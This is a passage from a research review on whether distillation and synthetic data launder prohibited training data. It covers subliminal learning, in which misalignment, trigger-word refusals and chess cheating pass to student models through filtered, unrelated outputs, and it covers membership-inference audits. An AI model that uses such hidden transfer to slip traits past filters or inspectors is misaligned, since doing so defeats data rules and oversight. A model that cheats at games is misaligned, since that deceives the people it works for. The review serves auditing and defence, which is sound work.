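Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, repeated the laundering experiment with models that write text. Their teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, fine-tuned on either GPQA or the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. They distilled these into students of the same size and smaller, using either 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or 3,000 number sequences generated by the teacher. Some students trained on the teacher's text and others on its logits. Most runs used a single random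 seed.

For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, they added the control that the first study lacked, a teacher with no benchmark training. Its accuracy (in per cent) was:

| Student's training | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 26.26 | 26.26 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Numbers, as text | 28.28 | 29.80 | 47.44 | 56.31 |
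| Numbers, with logits | 28.28 | 29.29 | 51.96 | 55.46 |
| Dolly, as text | 26.26 | 31.31 | 49.23 | 57.25 |
| Dolly, with logits | 25.76 | 29.80 | 48.98 | 56.66 |

The GPQA figures are weak evidence because the differences are small on a 198-question test. The scores of students trained on the two teachers' number sequences differ by three questions, and the largest difference, with Dolly text, is ten.

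The ARC figures are more persuasive, with differences between the two teachers of 3.5 to 8.9 points on a test of over a thousand questions. They also measure something different, because the ARC teacher had trained only on the training questions and its students couldn't have inherited the test answers. The students might have inherited scientific knowledge or a better way of handling multiple-choice questions, and these scores don't separate the two.

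In the Gemma family, the ARC effect nearly vanished. Mansurov and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since Gemma-4B already scored 89.42% before distillation. That explanation fits the larger student, whose ARC-trained teacher was slightly worse than the original model, but it doesn't fit Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82% and ended between 76.88% and 78.16% even though its teacher scored 88.57%. So whatever helped the Qwen student doesn't help every student with room to improve.

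In the same study, Mansurov's group tested a much narrower property by training teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words. The teachers refused such requests at least 98.5% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused 1.72% of them, slightly below the 2.19% for models with no distillation. Students that learned from logits on Dolly questions refused up to 85.5%. The sampled text evidently contained too little evidence of the habit for students to learn it, while the logits carried traces of it even when the teacher answered normally. A capability that permitted prompts never elicit might transfer the same way. If so, a rule could reasonably treat access to a teacher's logits as riskier than access to its text.

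### Whether a filtered subject comes back

Benchmark answers are an unusual kind of prohibited data because nobody wants them for their own sake. Rules about medical records or weapons research raise a more practical question, which is whether a student model still learns a subject from a teacher that knows it when the developer has filtered that subject out of the student's data.

An image classifier can pass on knowledge that is missing from the student's training images. Besides removing the 3s, Hinton and colleagues tried distilling their digit classifier using only images of 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong. Lowering its learned preference for answering "7" or "8" cut that to 13.2%, although it had never trained on the other eight digits. They again tuned the correction on the test set. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) gives a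 milder example. A student trained only on grey digits handled coloured ones better because its teacher had trained on coloured digits.

In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much transfer depends on the student's permitted data. They sorted photographs into 20 broad classes and split each class into five domains by the kind of object, so "fish" might mean trout in one domain and sharks in another. They trained a teacher on domains 0 and 1, scoring above 95% on each, and then trained a student on the teacher's logits.

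When the student's images came only from domain 0, it scored 37.80% on domain 1. This was between its scores on domains 2 and 3 (45.30% and 36.90%), which the teacher had never seen either, so the teacher's knowledge of domain 1 apparently hadn't passed to the student. In a second test, half of the student's images came from domain 4, which was also new to the teacher. The student's score on domain 1 rose to 77.15%, even though it still hadn't seen any images from that domain, while its scores on domains 2 and 3 stayed below 50%. Michel and colleagues suggest that the teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar images brings out more of its general knowledge.

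In longer runs with several teachers, using handwritten digits as the outside images slightly lowered the student's average accuracy, presumably because digits have too little in common with photographs. The student also lost much of the knowledge it had recovered about domain 1 after learning from a second teacher that didn't know that domain, with its score on it dropping from 77.15% to 43.30%.

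These students learned general features that extend to new images. Students can sometimes also recover memorised facts that can't be inferred from other data, though this should be harder. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) made teachers memorise a finite set of inputs and labels, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for a fraction of the set. The students recovered some of the labels the teachers had memorised for the rest.

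Some work on language models addresses the question indirectly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data can produce models that lack the knowledge and resist later fine-tuning meant to restore it. The paper hypothesizes that filtering suits this kind of knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small number of documents. That would be encouraging for rules on training data, provided that no generator model paraphrases those documents.

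*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on the opposite case, where the teacher's capability had been suppressed. Researchers took a teacher that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability, and distilled it into a new model from scratch. The student could match a model trained only on harmless data, so a student can lack what its teacher lacks. This makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that a student would acquire the knowledge of a teacher trained on unfiltered data.

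No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a language model can regain knowledge of a filtered subject from a teacher's text after passages on that subject are removed. This is the most important test for data rules, and it would need no new technique. An experimenter would pretrain several identical students on a corpus with one subject filtered out. One student would then train on text from a teacher that knows the subject, another on text from a teacher with the same gap, and a third on the knowledgeable teacher's text after a filter had deleted every passage on the subject. If the third student beat the second on questions about the subject, knowledge of it would have passed through the filtered text. Repeating the comparison with students that share the teacher's initialisation would show whether shared initialisation makes the filter less effective.

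A model called talkie is close to an accidental experiment of this kind. Its makers pretrained it on text from before 1931, then used modern models to turn it into a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers, and talkie trained on its own conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, points out that using these models could have introduced knowledge from after 1930.

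Talkie's makers also built what they call a modern twin, with the same architecture but trained on recent web text. *Introducing talkie* reports that leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the twin's lead on tests of knowledge. The missing experiment could use those omitted questions. Asking talkie them before and after its training with Claude would give a first estimate of how much post-1930 knowledge the training added.

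## Experiments on traits carried by unrelated data

A filter that deletes every passage on a prohibited subject leaves the rest of the teacher's text in place, and that text can change the student too. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, trained students on text that had nothing to do with a particular trait of the teacher, and the students acquired the trait anyway. *Nature* published an extended version in April 2026. The procedure has five steps:

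1. Give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), such as one that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write something narrow, such as continuations of number lists, computer code, or worked reasoning on maths problems.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait. For number lists, the filter keeps only outputs that match a strict format.
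4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what remains, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student about the trait, for instance what its favourite animal is.

Student models trained on number lists from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control is needed because fine-tuning on almost any data can shift a model's answers to open-ended questions.

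Cloud and colleagues got similar results with a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists, but a student trained on the lists still became misaligned. Training on the teacher's reasoning about maths problems also passed on misalignment, even after they filtered out incorrect or harmful examples.

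To check whether the filters had missed some clue, the researchers asked language models to classify the data, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. They also tried students built on other models, which should have learned the trait too if the numbers had any general meaning. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model).

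### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's initialisation. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a model's output on input $x$, and let teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$. Training has moved the teacher a small distance, to $\theta_0+\epsilon u$. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about $\epsilon Ju$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

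$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\epsilon\,J^{\top}Ju,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is. It moves closer unless the teacher's training made no difference to the output on $x$. If moving along $u$ improved the teacher's performance on some task, a small step with a component along $u$ also improves the student's, even though the student never trained on that task.

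The argument fails when the two models have different starting points. Most of the gap between their outputs then comes from that difference, their derivatives no longer match, and the product can be positive or negative.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only a single small step. Real students take thousands of steps, usually on sampled text, which gives a noisier signal. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher far from the starting point gives a clearer signal, but that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. The theorem therefore helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

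Cloud and colleagues used a handwritten-digit classifier to illustrate how unrelated data can carry a trait. The classifier had ten outputs, one for each digit, plus a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student, starting from the same initial parameters, to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify handwritten digits, although its training included no digit images, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

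The auxiliary and digit outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Learning digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which changed its auxiliary outputs even on noise. To match those outputs, the student had to change its own hidden layers in a similar way. In the formal set-up in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student's final weights, which turn hidden features into digit scores, receive no training. They remain at the random values from which the teacher's weights started, and this shared starting point makes them usable.

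The theorem shows that a shared initialisation is enough for some transfer, not that transfer requires it. An unofficial summary from DAIR.AI Academy, *Subliminal Learning*, reports that the *Nature* version adds digit experiments in which traits pass between models with different initialisations. The wording about language models has also softened, from Cloud and colleagues' 2025 statement that the effect "only occurs" between models with the same base to "mainly" in Nature Asia's account of the later version.

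### Is it an artefact of how people fine-tune?

Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For each weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns and a matrix $A$ with $r$ rows, and the model then uses

$$W=W_0+\frac{a}{r}BA$$

where $a$ controls the size of the change. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

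Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was usually strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

The prompt made an even bigger difference. Nief's group fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. An inspector who tested it without that prompt would have seen almost no sign of the preference, since the student mentioned wolves in 13.0% of answers with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained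 model.

The claim about LoRA has not held up. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, pointed out that Nief's group had used one learning rate for every rank, although the best rate depends on the rank. With the rate tuned, low ranks learned the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data, but every LoRA rank worked with 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning came close as the data grew to a million. Up to 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples were less effective than two passes over 25,800 different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed the effect under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. A million short lists of numbers isn't much data by the standards of distillation, so needing more data gives little reassurance.

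Feng also found that sampling a student's answers can miss a trait the student already has. In one run, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave the word rose steadily from the start. The samples missed this rise because the usual sampling settings never choose very unlikely words.

The fragility that Nief's group described is real, though, and could distort the published record. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that researchers may be tempted to focus on traits that transferred and drop the others. Even in the original study, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

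### What the numbers carry

A teacher model might pass on a trait through associations in its data. For example, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. A clever enough reader could find such associations. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether associations carry the trait by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out learned associations and weaken the effect, but it should strengthen the effect if the trait travels through accidental quirks of the weights, because noise creates more of them. The noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe accept that this doesn't prove that quirks are the only cause.

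Their explanation accounts for the advantage of related models, since a student must share its teacher's quirks to benefit from them. It also fits earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

A result from Tang's group is harder to reconcile with it. They recorded how often a biased teacher wrote each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, a family of small research models, students trained on the resulting lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another open family, they acquired 5% to 36%. Some of the signal can therefore come from a few numbers appearing too often. An inspector could detect this by comparing the lists with ones from the unbiased model, but still wouldn't know that the excess was related to elephants.

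Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns something equivalent to a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They found that preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the model directly, such as raccoons and giraffes, didn't pass to students. The vectors also helped most in predicting text from the same model, which fits the weaker transfer between different models.

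### Teachers and students from different families

Tang's group made the most systematic test of whether the two models have to be related. They trained thousands of students on number lists from animal-loving teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. These are the results for Pythia, with the gain measured in percentage points of probability for the animal's name:

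| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Each row has more successes than chance would produce, so none of the shared properties is necessary. But the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, as most students of unrelated teachers did. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

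Results are similar in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists, which came from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, Llama had named cats in none of 1,000 answers, so the small effect is probably real, although each setting was run only once.

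Numbers are an unusually poor medium, however, and a developer who launders data would use ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural language, even after filters had removed references to them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links such transfer to teachers answering a broad range of questions. It is therefore less certain that transfer requires closely related models in the kind of corpus an inspector is likely to receive.

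The need for a shared starting point is less certain still when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another of Tang's experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents and trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in a comparison among Pythia models a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. However, this method lets the teacher raise the probability of "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation cut the effect sharply, and almost none of it survived between two sizes of Pythia. An inspector could therefore detect much of this signal, but only with the stored probabilities as well as the text.

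Testing a teacher model's behaviour wouldn't establish what it passes on to its students. Tang's group taught several teachers to prefer bears, using documents that differed only in where the statement of preference appeared. When the statement came at the beginning rather than the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students picked up substantially less of it. They conclude that one has to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. This supports the lineage reading of a data rule, though the group wasn't writing about such rules.

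### From preferences to skills

The *Nature* version acknowledges that favourite animals are simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested harder traits, with the teacher and student built on the same Qwen model in each main experiment.

The most demanding test by Dubiński's group used a small neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Its 420 parameters were random, so no model could have learned its behaviour from the web. A teacher trained on 50,000 examples predicted the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The group then had the teacher write 250,000 lists of words and answer 10,000 general requests, and removed any text that contained a digit or a word used in the task's prompt. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining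 text reached 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best linear formula. A student trained on the text alone scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

Training on text alone improved a skill the student already had. The original Qwen counted letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. After training on a letter-counting expert's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, its accuracy rose to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted LoRA to part of the network in both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Nemotron, a model with a different base, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

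Dubiński's group also passed on a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, but it wrote only number lists for its students. Students that learned from its probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on the others. Students that learned from the text alone needed about 3.4 million examples before the habit appeared, and it peaked at 17.0%. In a third case, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

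The random network is the only one of these skills that the student clearly didn't already have in some form, and it was transferred only through probabilities. Training may have brought out the others from something already present. Syla and Li (2026) interpret such experiments generally this way in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on an MIT lecture. The distinction between bringing out an existing skill and adding a new one matters for data rules, because a student trained on permitted data would lack the contents of a medical record or a weapons manual. None of these experiments has transferred a body of facts through unrelated text.

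### What a reader of the corpus can miss

Syla and Li describe why reading examples one at a time is a weak test. Let $s$ be the instruction that gives the teacher its trait. For a prompt $p_i$ and response $r_i$ in the corpus, the evidence for the trait is

$$\ell_i=\log\Pr[r_i\mid p_i,s]-\log\Pr[r_i\mid p_i]$$

Because training uses the whole corpus, its effect depends roughly on the sum of these terms. Suppose that a typical response is 1% more likely with the trait than without it. No reader, human or machine, could detect the trait from one such response, but a set of 10,000 is about $10^{43}$ times more likely with the trait than without it.

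The same sum would be an excellent test if an inspector had the teacher both with and without the trait and knew which trait to look for. For prohibited data, the inspector would need a second version of model A trained on everything except D, which ordinarily doesn't exist. Hadley and Gultepe suggest an audit that needs only the original model. They averaged the changes that training on a corpus would make to that model and found that the average correlated with the teacher's bias, but they had installed the bias with a steering vector. The correlation might not appear if the teacher had instead been trained on prohibited documents.

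A model can introduce a trait by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Syla and Li describe a method that takes an existing set of paired answers, scores each pair by how much the trait would strengthen the model's preference for the better answer, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Feng kept the top 5% of pairs in one such dataset, and a student model trained on them began to mention owls in its stories. An inspector could confirm that every sentence came from a permitted source and still miss the influence of the model that selected the pairs.

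A synthetic corpus may still change the student model even if nobody can find anything forbidden in it. To check compliance with a rule about dispositions, such as a ban on learning from a misaligned model, an inspector would need to know which model wrote or selected the text. For a rule about facts, finding nothing forbidden in the text is better evidence of compliance, because the easiest way for a teacher model to pass on a fact is to state it.

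## Experiments on finding the original data in the student

A rights holder who suspects laundering often has only the student and a copy of D to examine, not the synthetic corpus. The usual tool is membership inference. Training on a text raises the probability that a model gives it and so lowers the model's loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the text's tokens. Low loss alone is weak evidence of training, because any competent model predicts a nursery rhyme or a standard licence notice well. The test has to find loss that is unusually low for a text of that kind. Some tests compare the loss with that of a second model that never trained on the text. Others adjust for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, or look only at the words to which the model gives the lowest probability, since an unseen text usually contains a few that the model rates as very unlikely.

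Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Even with a good AUC, a test can support an accusation about one record only if it catches enough training records at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

A student that never trained on D has low loss on D's records only if it has copied its teacher's behavior on them.

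### Membership through a teacher

Several privacy researchers had proposed distillation as a defence, reasoning that a student that learns only from a teacher's answers can't reveal much about the teacher's data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this idea with an existing method, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, half of them with the record in question and half without it. Each shadow model gives a logit to the record's correct label, and the attacker fits a bell curve to the logits from each half. If the model under examination gives the logit $s$, the score is

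$$\Lambda=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two curves. A high ratio means that the model behaves like those that trained on the record.

The stronger version of the attack trains shadow teachers and distills a shadow student from each. This requires knowing the target student's training inputs. A second version compares the target student directly with shadow teachers and doesn't require those inputs.

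Jagielski and colleagues used four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Purchase100 (shopping records), Texas100 (hospital records) and WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles). The teacher and student trained on separate parts of each. Distillation lowered the attack's success on average, but a few records gained almost no protection, and under a privacy rule those records matter more than the average. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase100 and 4 on Texas100.

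They then designed an attack that uses only the probabilities the teacher gave to the student's training images, without any model's output on the record itself. In one example, the record was a photograph of a red parrot. Using the teacher's probabilities for ten other images, the attack inferred with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training set. Two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

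This indirect attack required 4,000 shadow models, so it took too much computation for Jagielski and colleagues to run on the Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it identified 1 record in 1,000, which is ten times the rate from guessing but would be of little use to an inspector.

A side result complicates the advice to ask for the synthetic corpus before the model. The attack on the student worked better than the attack on the teacher's answers, even though the student can't contain more information about D than those answers do. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training interpolates between the answers and makes the information easier to extract. The data processing inequality applies to the best possible test, but inspectors have only existing tests. An inspector who can get both the corpus and the student should test both.

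The teacher's answers also revealed more about its training images when the student's images included near-duplicates of them. A developer who removes D from the student's corpus but leaves close copies will therefore leak more about D, and an inspector who gets a positive result has to consider whether the copies alone explain it.

### Language models

The small image classifiers in these experiments trained in seconds, but retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical. Later work has therefore mostly used tests that need at most one reference model.

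Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, divided 11,000 records from the Dolly instruction dataset into a private half for the teacher and a public half for the student. Their teachers were versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and they tried six distillation methods and seven membership tests. No method brought every test down to chance. One of the stronger tests had an AUC on the student of 0.64 with the best method for privacy and 0.83 with the worst.

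These results are much worse for an inspector at low false positive rates. At a 5% false positive rate, the tests caught an average of 7.35% of training records with the largest GPT-2 student, not much more than the 5% that guessing would catch. For the OPT students, the average was about 1.8% at a 1% false positive rate. If an inspector thought it 50% likely that the teacher had trained on a record, a positive result at that rate should raise the estimate to only about 65%.

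On OPT, training on the teacher's text alone leaked more at low false positive rates than training on its probabilities, though it might seem safer. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack caught 67% more records than it did with the other training methods. Zhang and colleagues think that the teachers were copying sentences from the private data into their output. If so, an inspector with the synthetic corpus could search it for D's sentences, and the developer could have done the same before training.

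The experiment's conditions also favoured the tests. The teachers had been fine-tuned on only 5,500 records, and most of the tests had AUCs above 0.85 on the teachers themselves. A record in a trillion-token pretraining corpus affects the teacher much less, and Jagielski's group found that records that were hard to detect in the teacher tended to be hard to detect in the student too. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) reports similar overall test accuracy for teachers and students, with the students protecting training records less well and other records better. So distillation doesn't reliably hide records, but it also won't make a test effective if that test barely works on the teacher.

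An inspector can also give the student the start of a record and check whether it continues the record word for word. A long exact match is easier to explain to a court than a loss score. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorised text passes from a teacher to a student. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million passages of web text and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student. They also trained a second 1.4-billion-parameter model directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

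The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the directly trained small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student could recite only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not. The student trained on the same passages as the teacher, with the teacher's probabilities as its targets, so this wasn't a laundering experiment. But training on the same passages should make it easier for the student to inherit what the teacher memorised, so a student distilled on other text would probably recite even fewer.

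Students that learned from the teacher's text inherited 2.7 times as many of these teacher-specific passages as students that learned from its probabilities. Borkar and colleagues also cite a machine-translation study by Dankers and Raunak, in which students trained on their teachers' translations typically inherited what the teachers had memorised. So a developer who launders data through text hides it less well, at least from this test, than one who can use the probabilities.

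The teacher and the directly trained model had both memorised 676 of the 706 passages that the student could recite. These were mostly predictable, compressible text, so reciting one is poor evidence that it came through a teacher. An inspector also cannot compile one list of telltale passages for every suspect model, because models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families memorised entirely different passages when trained on the same data.

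Recitation and membership tests can also give different results, so a developer who passes one may still fail the other. In the Dolly experiment, membership tests worked best on creative writing and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90, and worst on tasks such as classification and questions about a supplied passage, which had the most recitation. Distilling at higher temperatures made Borkar's students recite less but made Jagielski's reveal slightly more about membership.

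### When the student trained on rewritten documents

All these tests give the model a record in its original wording, so they are poorly suited to cases where the developer trained on a rewritten version. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles and another on the same articles laundered into lyrics, then ran five standard tests on each model with the original articles. The AUCs were between 0.97 and 1.00 for the first model and between 0.52 and 0.60 for the second. With 100 training texts and 100 others, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so most of the second model's scores are indistinguishable from guessing, though the highest may be slightly better.

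Lyrics are close to the worst case for detection, though. When Li's group tried 23 styles of rewriting on a Pythia model, tests with the original articles had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.69. Rewriting an encyclopedia article as a news report presumably preserves much of the wording.

Their remedy, synthesis data reversion, is to guess how the developer rewrote the documents and then test the model with similar rewrites. Besides D, the inspector needs a set of comparable texts that the developer certainly didn't use, a language model to do the rewriting, and access to the suspect model.

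In the first stage, the inspector looks for the style. The rewriting model produces a typical opening sentence for each of 23 kinds of writing, such as a recipe, an interview or a sermon. The inspector adapts some of D's first sentences to each opening, gives them to the suspect model and measures its confidence, which is the average probability of its top choice at each token of the continuation. A model that trained on lyrics should be more confident after a lyrical opening. The inspector keeps the five styles with the highest confidence, rewrites all of D and all the comparison texts in each, and runs a membership test on the results. The style that best separates the two sets goes on to the next stage.

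The second stage works out details, such as whether the lyrics had vivid imagery or short lines. The inspector rewrites a few documents and gives the suspect model only the first sentence of each to continue. The continuation may resemble the text the suspect model trained on. The rewriting model compares it with the inspector's version and proposes changes to the instruction. The inspector keeps a change only if it improves the membership test, and repeats the process several times.

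The table gives the average AUC of the tests for five of the styles, before and after this search:

| Style that the developer used | Tests with original texts | Tests with inferred rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | 0.540 | 0.692 |
| Sermon | 0.541 | 0.627 |
| Academic article | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| News report | 0.793 | 0.904 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.792 | 0.923 |

The simple loss test's average AUC across all 23 styles rose from 0.637 to 0.766. At a 5% false positive rate, the test caught 26.2% of the training texts, up from 10.7%, and at 1% it caught 11.2%, up from 4.7%. The gains were almost as large for ten rewriting instructions outside the 23 styles. So the method recovers a useful part of the signal but misses most of the training texts at any false positive rate low enough to support an accusation.

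The search doesn't need to identify the style correctly. For the news report, it settled on a list of frequently asked questions and still reached 0.904. The inspector also doesn't need the developer's rewriting model. GPT-4o had done the laundering, and Claude worked as well as GPT-4o for the inspector's rewrites. Results were mixed when people had done the rewriting. With sentences they had made more polite, the loss test improved from 0.687 to 0.751, but another test got worse.

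The search keeps whichever instruction best separates D from the comparison texts, so it could create the very difference it is meant to detect. Li and colleagues checked this by running the search on a model that had trained on neither the texts nor any rewritten version of them. The AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.50, so the method didn't produce false evidence in this test.

A more serious limitation is that the suspect models were trained heavily on very little data, just 100 rewritten texts repeated 30 times. A developer who mixed rewritten documents into a large pretraining corpus and used each one once would leave much less evidence to find. The method also uses the suspect model's token probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide. Finally, it depends on each rewritten text having one original. If model A writes freely after training on D, no instruction turns a document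 in D into a document in S, so the search has nothing definite to recover.

### Comparing whole collections

The Dolly results show how weak evidence about single records can add up. Averaged over tests and distillation methods, the AUC on the smallest GPT-2 student was only 0.576, far too low to show that any particular record was used. But the comparison involved 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, so the standard error is about 0.013. If the two sets are otherwise alike, a single test with that AUC would be nearly six standard errors above chance, which is strong evidence about the set as a whole.

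Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), largely the same group that studied rewriting, built a test specifically for whole collections of data in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise over many small steps, which is slow, so developers often distil them into students that do it in one step. The group trained three diffusion teachers, one each on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces, using half of each dataset and holding out the rest. Each teacher then generated 100,000 images, and the students trained only on those.

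Three record-level tests did better than chance on the teachers but fell to near chance on the students. This happened with both distillation methods and all three datasets. Training the teacher for longer made the original records easier to detect in the teacher but made no difference to detection in the students.

Li and colleagues then compared collections of images using maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is

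$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by $\alpha$. Here $x$ and $y$ stand for features that a network has computed from the images, since a comparison of raw pixels would be very noisy. For two collections $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\bar{k}(P,P)+\bar{k}(Q,Q)-2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

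where $\bar{k}(P,Q)$ is the average of $k$ when one image comes at random from $P$ and the other from $Q$. The first two terms give the average similarity within each collection, and the last subtracts the similarity between them. If the collections have the same distribution, the result is zero.

The inspector draws 400 images each from D, from a reference collection that the developer certainly didn't use, and from the student's output, then checks whether the student's images are closer to D than to the reference. The inspector repeats this 100 times with each of ten kernels and counts D as training data if the student's images are closer to D more than 54% of the time. Li and colleagues train a neural network to adjust each kernel so that it separates the collections better. This would normally require known training images, which the inspector lacks, so they use the student's output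 instead.

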